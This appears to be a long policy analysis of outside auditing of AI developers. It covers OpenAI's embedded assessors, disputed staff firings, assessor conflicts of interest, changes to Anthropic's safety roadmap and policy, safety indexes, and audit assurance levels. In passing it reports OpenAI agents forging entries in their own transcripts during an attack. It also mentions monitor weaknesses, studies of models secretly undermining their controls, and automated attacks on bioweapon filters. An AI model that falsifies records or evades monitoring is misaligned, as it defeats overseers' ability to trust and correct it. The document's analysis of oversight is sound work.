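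The researchers found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The need to keep details of unfixed security weaknesses private does not explain why the assessors could not say whether OpenAI had removed anything.

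On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table summarises the first assessments, drawing mainly on quotations from OpenAI and the assessors in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one stage of its training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

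| Assessor | Subject | Records | Staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None listed | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
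| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | Researchers who can provide context | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons learned as the work proceeds |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will ask whether training rewards models for undermining the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. These questions address the root cause of the Hugging Face attack more directly than the August investigation did, because Apollo can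 see what the training rewarded.

Apollo's right to publish is also stronger than the one OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. Unusually, if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal.

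METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement, but its assessment is limited to a single training run, within which METR can set its own priorities. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two sides agree on the scope. Transluce has only six weeks, although both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

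Goodfire studies interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. This role is less like an audit, and thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work. It may well make models safer, but it does not give the public much of a check on OpenAI.

The next table compares these agreements with the earlier pilot and with Accenture's role, using the six conditions of separation.

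| Condition | METR's four-company pilot | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Companies agreed to let METR in | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR, from donations | Anthropic | METR takes no fee, and Transluce must disclose any it receives |
| What can they see? | Internal models and information the companies supplied | Access "comparable to an employee's", details unsettled | Agreed models and records, with limited access to staff |
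| Who sets the criteria? | METR | Unsettled in September | OpenAI and each assessor agree the scope |
| Who controls publication? | METR, but companies could redact or leave | Unsettled in September | Assessors, within OpenAI's redactions and limits |
| Who must act? | Each company decides for itself | Anthropic decides | OpenAI decides |

The main weakness of all three arrangements is that they largely leave the companies to appoint the assessors and decide whether to act on their findings. Anthropic promises the broadest access, but its assessor has the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI chose assessors with fewer commercial ties, except perhaps Goodfire, and gave them less access.

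### How close OpenAI came to "employee-like access"

In September Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* describes agreements that seemed to fall short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors appeared to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone outside Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that no assessor could read OpenAI's messages on Slack, where its staff discuss their work.

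The lack of access to internal messages is probably the more serious limit. House investigators learned from internal emails how much Boeing's employees knew about MCAS. An assessor who reads only training records and talks only to approved staff might miss similar evidence, such as the early warnings that OpenAI's staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could use an agreed process to get statements about what they had learned informally. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, unsafe or a threat to its intellectual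 property.

Some restrictions on assessors' access are easy to defend. Reuters reported in October that AI companies feared assessors might take secrets to rivals, and most employees do not have access to everything either. A six-week assessment of one set of tests may not need years of staff messages. But these are reasons to give assessors less access than an employee has, which is contrary to what Altman had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the new agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it did so, and took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge.

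thezvi also complained that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Broader access alone would not fix this, because the subject is outside the agreed scope. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and in November it accepted less. It called the agreement a step towards broader rights. That may prove right, particularly if Apollo uses its right to publish the limits of its work. If it started at once, its four months would end in mid-March 2027.

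### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the beginning of October, before it had signed these agreements, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR had been his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's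 report, quotes Balesni as saying that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had disclosed in their public letter. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with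 an outside assessor. It gave no further details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about confidential information and also annoy managers by being outspoken. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites a claim in the three employees' letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He and OpenAI may therefore disagree partly about which details were sensitive. A written rule about what staff can tell an assessor would prevent some such disputes and make employees more confident that they can speak safely.

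The three warned that their dismissals would frighten colleagues. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. This evidence is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI's reasons were sound. Employees who know only that two colleagues lost their jobs after working closely with assessors may decide to say as little as possible to future assessors.

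Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, though it was narrower than METR wanted. All three former employees thought the November terms fell short of Altman's promise. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only with real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

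### Money and personal ties

AI assessors used to be small, and most still are. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC reported on the field in October. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The two amounts are not quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR has far more money than it did.

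METR says it takes no payment from AI companies' employees either. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it said that its free use of models and its work with unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in the assessment had close personal relationships with such staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

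Transluce's published *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that OpenAI employees gave 6% of its revenue in 2025 and Anthropic employees gave 32%. These donations were unrestricted, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. As of early November 2026, it had not carried out any paid assessments.

The usual worry about such donations is that an assessor will go easy on its donors' employer. But Transluce, which is assessing OpenAI, received more than five times as much money from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, as from OpenAI employees. Donors who own Anthropic shares might benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI. Transluce refuses funding that comes with editorial control, so donors cannot control what it writes, but they could stop giving.

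Transluce also holds no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in one from assessing that developer's systems. It discloses any funding from the developer it is assessing, from that developer's immediate competitors or from employees of either. The rule on personal interests does not automatically bar someone with Anthropic shares from assessing its competitor OpenAI, although staff must report such conflicts and Transluce may take further steps.

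### Bak-Coleman's criticism

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the whole field is too close to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He finds that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the assessors, and that staff move among all three. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the conflicts would trust an assessment materially less. He expects that few people would call the assessors independent if the same arrangement involved oil companies.

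Bak-Coleman's second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), points out that the AEF-1 standard's checklist covers whether assessors currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or hope to work there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up had been discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about employment. A former OpenAI employee also contributed to METR's report on the four-company pilot, but its checklist does not mention his recent job.

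Bak-Coleman's other main example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and is now assessing OpenAI. The standard bars a company from controlling its own assessor but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. It would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still has one. Nobody has shown that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. Goodfire declined, which suggests some wish to stay independent. It is still awkward for an assessor to have one AI company as an investor and another as a possible buyer.

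His criticism of the standard is well founded. A question about recent jobs and job offers would be easy to add, and medical researchers have answered similar ones for years. He knows of the job talks because METR disclosed them in its own report, even though the checklist did not require it. That speaks well of METR, but a standard should not depend on assessors volunteering such information.

The broader argument is harder to assess. Bak-Coleman shows that the connections exist and could reasonably reduce trust, but not that they have changed any findings. The direction of any bias is also unclear. Donors who give because they fear that AI could destroy humanity, a claim Bak-Coleman dismisses, may prefer assessors who find danger, while shareholders in AI companies may prefer reassurance. Some donors probably belong to both groups. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report in May was critical,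 which would be unexpected if METR were simply lenient.

Robin Bloomfield, who helped to found the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that assessors with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Aviation regulators rely on manufacturers' engineers for much the same reason. Excluding everyone with a past connection to an AI company might leave only assessors who could not understand what they were examining. Disclosure and recusal seem more workable, and having several assessors examine the same evidence would show whether those with ties to a company reach different conclusions from those without.

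Paying assessors from a common pool, as the auditors were paid in the Gujarat experiment, would remove some of the conflicts, because an assessor would not lose its fee by criticising a company. But companies would still control access. METR takes no fee, but it still softened its judgement calls in the four-company pilot to protect its relationships with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

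## Checking safety commitments from public documents

People without inside access to an AI company can still compare what it promised with what it later published. For example, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) records each change to the list in a dated log. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording of goals the company has finished or altered.

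Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the goals in the company's roadmap as "not hard commitments", and Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly. The company omits some details from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete text.

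### How Anthropic grades itself

The table lists most of the goals and what Anthropic had reported about them by 19 October 2026. A "bug bounty" is a programme that pays outsiders for finding ways around a company's safeguards.

| Goal | Target date | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
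| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
| Plan an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved in full |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
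| Check more systematically that Claude's training follows its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than bug bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Carry out a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

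Anthropic assesses itself in short notes, without scores. The notes are fairly candid. For example, Anthropic explained that it had moved the May deadline so the same people could work on more urgent security improvements. But nobody outside the company has to confirm the notes. The policy requires Anthropic to discuss missed goals in its risk reports, and to hire a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that Anthropic kept the roadmap up to date, but would not judge whether the security projects worked.

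Anthropic can meet some of the goals either by doing the work or by saying that it won't. After finishing its report on data retention, it had six weeks to set a new goal or announce that it would not, and it chose not to. By January 2027 it intends to publish proposals on the pace of AI development or explain why it has decided against them. This is reasonable because Anthropic may not know in advance whether a proposal will be worth publishing. But it makes a simple count of completed goals misleading, much as World Bank managers could complete a weak action plan in full.

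### Evidence for three of the goals

Anyone can check whether Anthropic has published a policy proposal by reading it. Most of the other goals concern work inside the company, which public documents can only partly confirm.

Anthropic's claim to have outdone its bug bounty participants is the most detailed. The company built an automated system to attack the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

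If accurate, this is a strong result, but the test was somewhat narrower than the goal, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons and concerned what hundreds of participants could find collectively. Fifty people might find fifty different weaknesses, and a system that beat the best of them on every question could still miss most of what the others found. Anthropic judged its own findings more substantial overall and plans to publish a fuller account. Readers could assess the claim better if that account explained how Anthropic scored the attacks and how many distinct weaknesses each side found. But Anthropic can't safely publish successful attacks of this kind, so an assessor would need inside access to run the system on new questions and mark the results.

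The output check is harder to assess from public evidence. It is meant to show that an output came from a particular set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This could reveal that an intruder had altered the model. Anthropic reports that the prototype works on its production systems, and that related changes have already exposed one rare and harmless fault. If Anthropic published the method, outside experts could look for flaws in the design. An assessor inside the company could test the check in practice by slightly altering a model's weights and seeing whether it detected the change.

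Claude's constitution is a public document describing how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic promised to keep the public version up to date, check training data against it and improve its tests of Claude's behaviour. Readers can confirm some of the testing from Anthropic's system cards. Only someone inside Anthropic can confirm that the public constitution matches the one used in training.

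Anthropic checked a representative sample of its training data, but stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later re-run also found nothing. These results could mean either that the data were sound or that the check was weak. An assessor with access could test the check by planting examples that violate the constitution and counting how many it catches.

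Anthropic retired this goal 18 days after its target date, saying it wanted to reconsider which alignment goals were most effective. It acknowledged testing its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than intended. The goal was therefore partly missed, though the word "retired" does not make that clear.

### Grades from outside the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity), governance and information sharing. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. Seven outside experts volunteered to grade each company in each area, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The experts decided how much weight to give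 each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists four companies that did not answer the survey. The other five answered it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The table also includes scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

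| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
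| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with better safety practices may have been more willing to answer, or answering may have improved their grades by giving the panel more to credit. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. The highest grade any company received for existential safety was D+.

Small changes in score between editions mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, which took it just below the 2.3 boundary. If the score is a plain average, one expert could have kept it at C+ by grading it one step higher in every area. The institute had also increased the number of indicators for current harms from seven to nine, so the two editions did not measure exactly the same things. xAI's score fell by 0.52, which is too much to dismiss in this way.

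The panel is more independent than the assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, because the companies do not choose its members or control what the institute publishes. But the panel sees much less than those assessors do, and no company has to act on its grades. Some members also campaign on AI, including Sneha Revanur, who leads a youth organisation that advocates regulation. These members may be inclined to grade harshly, though their expertise could still make their criticisms correct.

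The Hugging Face attack showed the limits of grading from public documents. The index, published on 7 July 2026, gave OpenAI only a C+ in risk assessment but still placed it slightly ahead of its competitors, partly for its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. The attack began four days later. OpenAI staff had noticed a warning sign around 26 May, before the panel stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the company had not told the public, so the panel had no way to know about it.

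Besides counting published policies, the panel considered results on safety tests, and it thought Meta had undermined its reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. The institute also found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct. However, ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and a company can do well on some of these by publishing more, even if nobody checks whether what it publishes is true.

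Mistral, a French company that releases models anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI. The objection is partly reasonable, because outsiders can test such models without permission, which partly makes up for a lack of published test results. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no full safety framework, or why Z.ai, which also releases open models, scored more than twice as high.

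Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index focuses more narrowly on disclosure. Developers earn points for publishing particular facts about a model, such as what data and how much computing power they used to train it. A high score means that a developer has disclosed a lot, but it does not establish that the model is safe or that anyone has verified the disclosures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate survey of the field, warns that outside tests do not always confirm what companies publish, which makes verification more important. It adds that leading AI companies are disclosing less.

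### When a company rewrites its promise

A company that rewrites a goal may progress towards the new version without getting closer to the old one. Similarly, the share of compliant systems in the Defense Department's Year 2000 figures rose partly because officials shortened the list. The table shows some of the changes Anthropic has made to its policy and its roadmap.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
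|---|---|---|
| Time between full rounds of model tests | Three months | Six months (October 2024) |
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Pause, with an exception related to competitors | Delay only in certain competitive situations (February 2026) |
| Outside review of risk reports | Required only for highly capable models and heavily redacted reports | Also required if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks (April 2026) |
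| Updating the public constitution | Within 90 days of relevant internal updates | Within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text (July 2026) |
| Staff who receive unredacted risk reports | Everyone with regular clearance | At least 200 employees (July 2026) |

The change on outside review makes Anthropic's commitment stricter, while the other four changes loosen its commitments. Anthropic described the change to the constitution deadline as a clarification. There is a sensible reason for it, since a revision that never reaches a deployed model affects few people, but it can delay publication by months. Suppose staff revised the constitution on 1 March and deployed a model trained on it on 1 July. The old wording would have required publication by 30 May, but the new wording allows until 29 September, so publishing in August would meet the goal only under the new wording.

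Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests after missing a deadline. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the policy in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It said a longer interval would prevent rushed work, which is plausible. It deserves credit for publishing the list, but it did not say how many requirements it checked, so readers cannot work out what share it met.

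### The end of the pause pledge

The most disputed change was the removal of Anthropic's pledge to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original 2023 policy set required safeguards for each capability level. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards for that level were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. A footnote allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version broadened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

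Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model, one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, in only two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

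Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic builds a highly capable model that it cannot make adequately safe, while two careless competitors are close behind. The old policy would have required it to pause or use the exception. The new policy would let it go ahead if it published a risk report and, if it relied heavily on comparing its risks with competitors', got approval from its board and the trust. An outsider could correctly report that Anthropic had kept all its current commitments, even though it had done what many people thought it had promised not to do.

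In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and it might not be able to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

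Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged accurate self-reports. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Defense Department managers similarly avoided reporting late completion dates because they feared the reaction. This is a good argument for separating the measurement of risk from the consequences of the result, but the new policy does so only partly. A finding that a model is highly capable can still require an outside review or a delay, and Anthropic still makes that finding itself.

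The Future of Life Institute's panel accused companies of "moving goalposts", and the institute recommended that Anthropic restore its pause pledge. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to view the new policy more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not fulfil. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pause pledges, though this does not show that they were following Anthropic.

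The critics are right that the new policy requires less, and Williams and Freund are right that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. They disagree mostly about whether an unreliable promise is better than none. An unreliable promise can still be useful, because a company that breaks it has to explain itself in public. That would have hurt Anthropic, which relies on its reputation for safety.

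Anthropic has also rewritten the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had probably crossed by November. The February version required a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In July Anthropic changed the comparison from that rate to the fastest sustained progress it had seen without significant help from AI, and excluded cases where AI only kept progress from slowing down.

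METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled does not exactly fit either the February or the July wording. AI may already have been giving Anthropic's researchers significant help during the earlier period METR used for comparison. If so, progress without that help would have been slower, and the true speed-up under the July wording could be higher than METR's estimate. Outsiders could judge Anthropic's promised analysis more easily if it applied both wordings to the same data.

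## Laws and standards for auditing AI developers

Most of what outsiders know about the inside of AI companies comes from access the companies chose to give, but legislators are starting to require it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers, beginning in 2028, and a bill in Congress would require audits nationwide. Other recent laws mostly require developers to assess their own risks and publish the results.

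### Four levels of assurance

A law can require an "audit" without specifying whether the auditor should spend three weeks testing one model or several years inspecting the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can trust an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
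|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' internal workings, samples of training and test records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and secret training runs |
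| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, the hardware and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that no one has thought of |

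Auditors would look for four kinds of danger: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can be wrong for the company. For example, a public chatbot may be well controlled while staff use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions. METR's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 had this limitation, since Anthropic already had more capable models.

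An auditor at the first level might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion resembles the limited assurance that financial auditors give, and it depends heavily on what the company told the auditor. At the second level, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, for example by repeating some of the company's tests.

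In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, although Anthropic's staff helped prepare the evidence.

The paper roughly estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the upper two. The Illinois law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost any of them less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Cost is therefore a weak argument against moderate audits of these companies.

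### Why the highest level assumes deception

The first two levels largely assume that the company is honest, which is reasonable if the likely problem is a mistake. An auditor can find careless work by checking a random sample, as with the hospital's fire doors. But a company with something to hide can put it where the auditor has no right to look, and even a perfect sample of everything else won't uncover it.

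How reliably an audit catches cheating matters most to readers who distrust the company. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer in a rival country is secretly training a forbidden model. If an audit always clears honest developers but also clears nine out of ten cheats, a clean report lowers the government's estimate from 10% to about 9%. If the audit clears only one cheat in twenty, a clean report lowers the estimate to about 0.6%.

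Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need AAL-4 audits to check that each was keeping to an agreement on AI safety. They borrow from methods for verifying arms control treaties. They think domestic regulators might also need such audits if AI became dangerous enough.

One of the main ways to audit an AI developer is to account for its computing power. Training a large model occupies many chips for weeks, so an auditor can compare what a company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. A company with 100,000 chips has 3 million chip-days to account for over 30 days. If its declared projects add up to 2.6 million, the auditor should ask how the other 400,000 were used.

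This works only if the records are genuine. At the third level, the auditor assumes that the monitoring works as intended. At the fourth, the auditor assumes that someone may have tried to falsify the records, so it also needs logs that reveal tampering, tests of the chips and several independent audit teams. Even an honest company might benefit from some of these precautions, because its records can be false without any employee having lied. OpenAI's agents, for example, forged entries in their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack.

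AAL-4 was not feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought it might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they were uncertain. If a law required AAL-4 now, auditors would probably claim more certainty than they had.

### How much access an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second scale with a confusingly similar name. Its three access levels describe what a company gives an outside evaluator testing one model for dangerous abilities.

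At AL1, the evaluator has black-box access and minimal information about the model. It can put questions to the model and read the answers but cannot look inside. At AL2, it has grey-box access, a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The company also supplies substantial information, which could cover its own tests and safeguards. At AL3, the evaluator has white-box access and comprehensive information. It can examine everything inside the model and retrain it.

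Deeper access helps because a model's answers can be ambiguous. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have been trained to refuse. An evaluator who can retrain the model to stop refusing has a much better chance of telling which. Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

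Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when a decision to release a model depends on the results. More access also brings more risk. Evaluators can infer details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably control these risks with measures used in other industries, such as secure rooms, temporary accounts and limits on what each person can see.

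The two scales measure different things, so a company could give an evaluator AL3 access to one model and achieve only AAL-1, because the evaluator would learn nothing about the company's other models or how it makes decisions. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood contributed to both papers, so the papers' agreement in favour of deeper access is not fully independent evidence for it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, takes a narrower view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes outside assessment as something developers use "where appropriate" to complement their internal work. An outsider might confirm a developer's results, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold for dangerous ability, or when a developer is trying out a new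 safeguard. For models far from a threshold, it thinks a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough.

It makes sense to use scarce assessors where the danger is greatest. The forum points out that few organisations can do rigorous assessments, and that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power. But the developer usually decides how far a model is from the threshold. If its tests understate what the model can do, it will ask for too little outside scrutiny. Occasional outside checks of models that developers consider safe would reduce this problem and require only modest resources.

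### Which rules are in force

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that follow it are presumed to have met the Act's requirements. Companies that sign the code must undergo independent evaluations to the extent that they can find qualified evaluators. That exception could be large while evaluators are scarce. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

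The code provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret these terms as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but a developer could reasonably argue that they require less access. The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, which is a first step towards government inspection in Europe.

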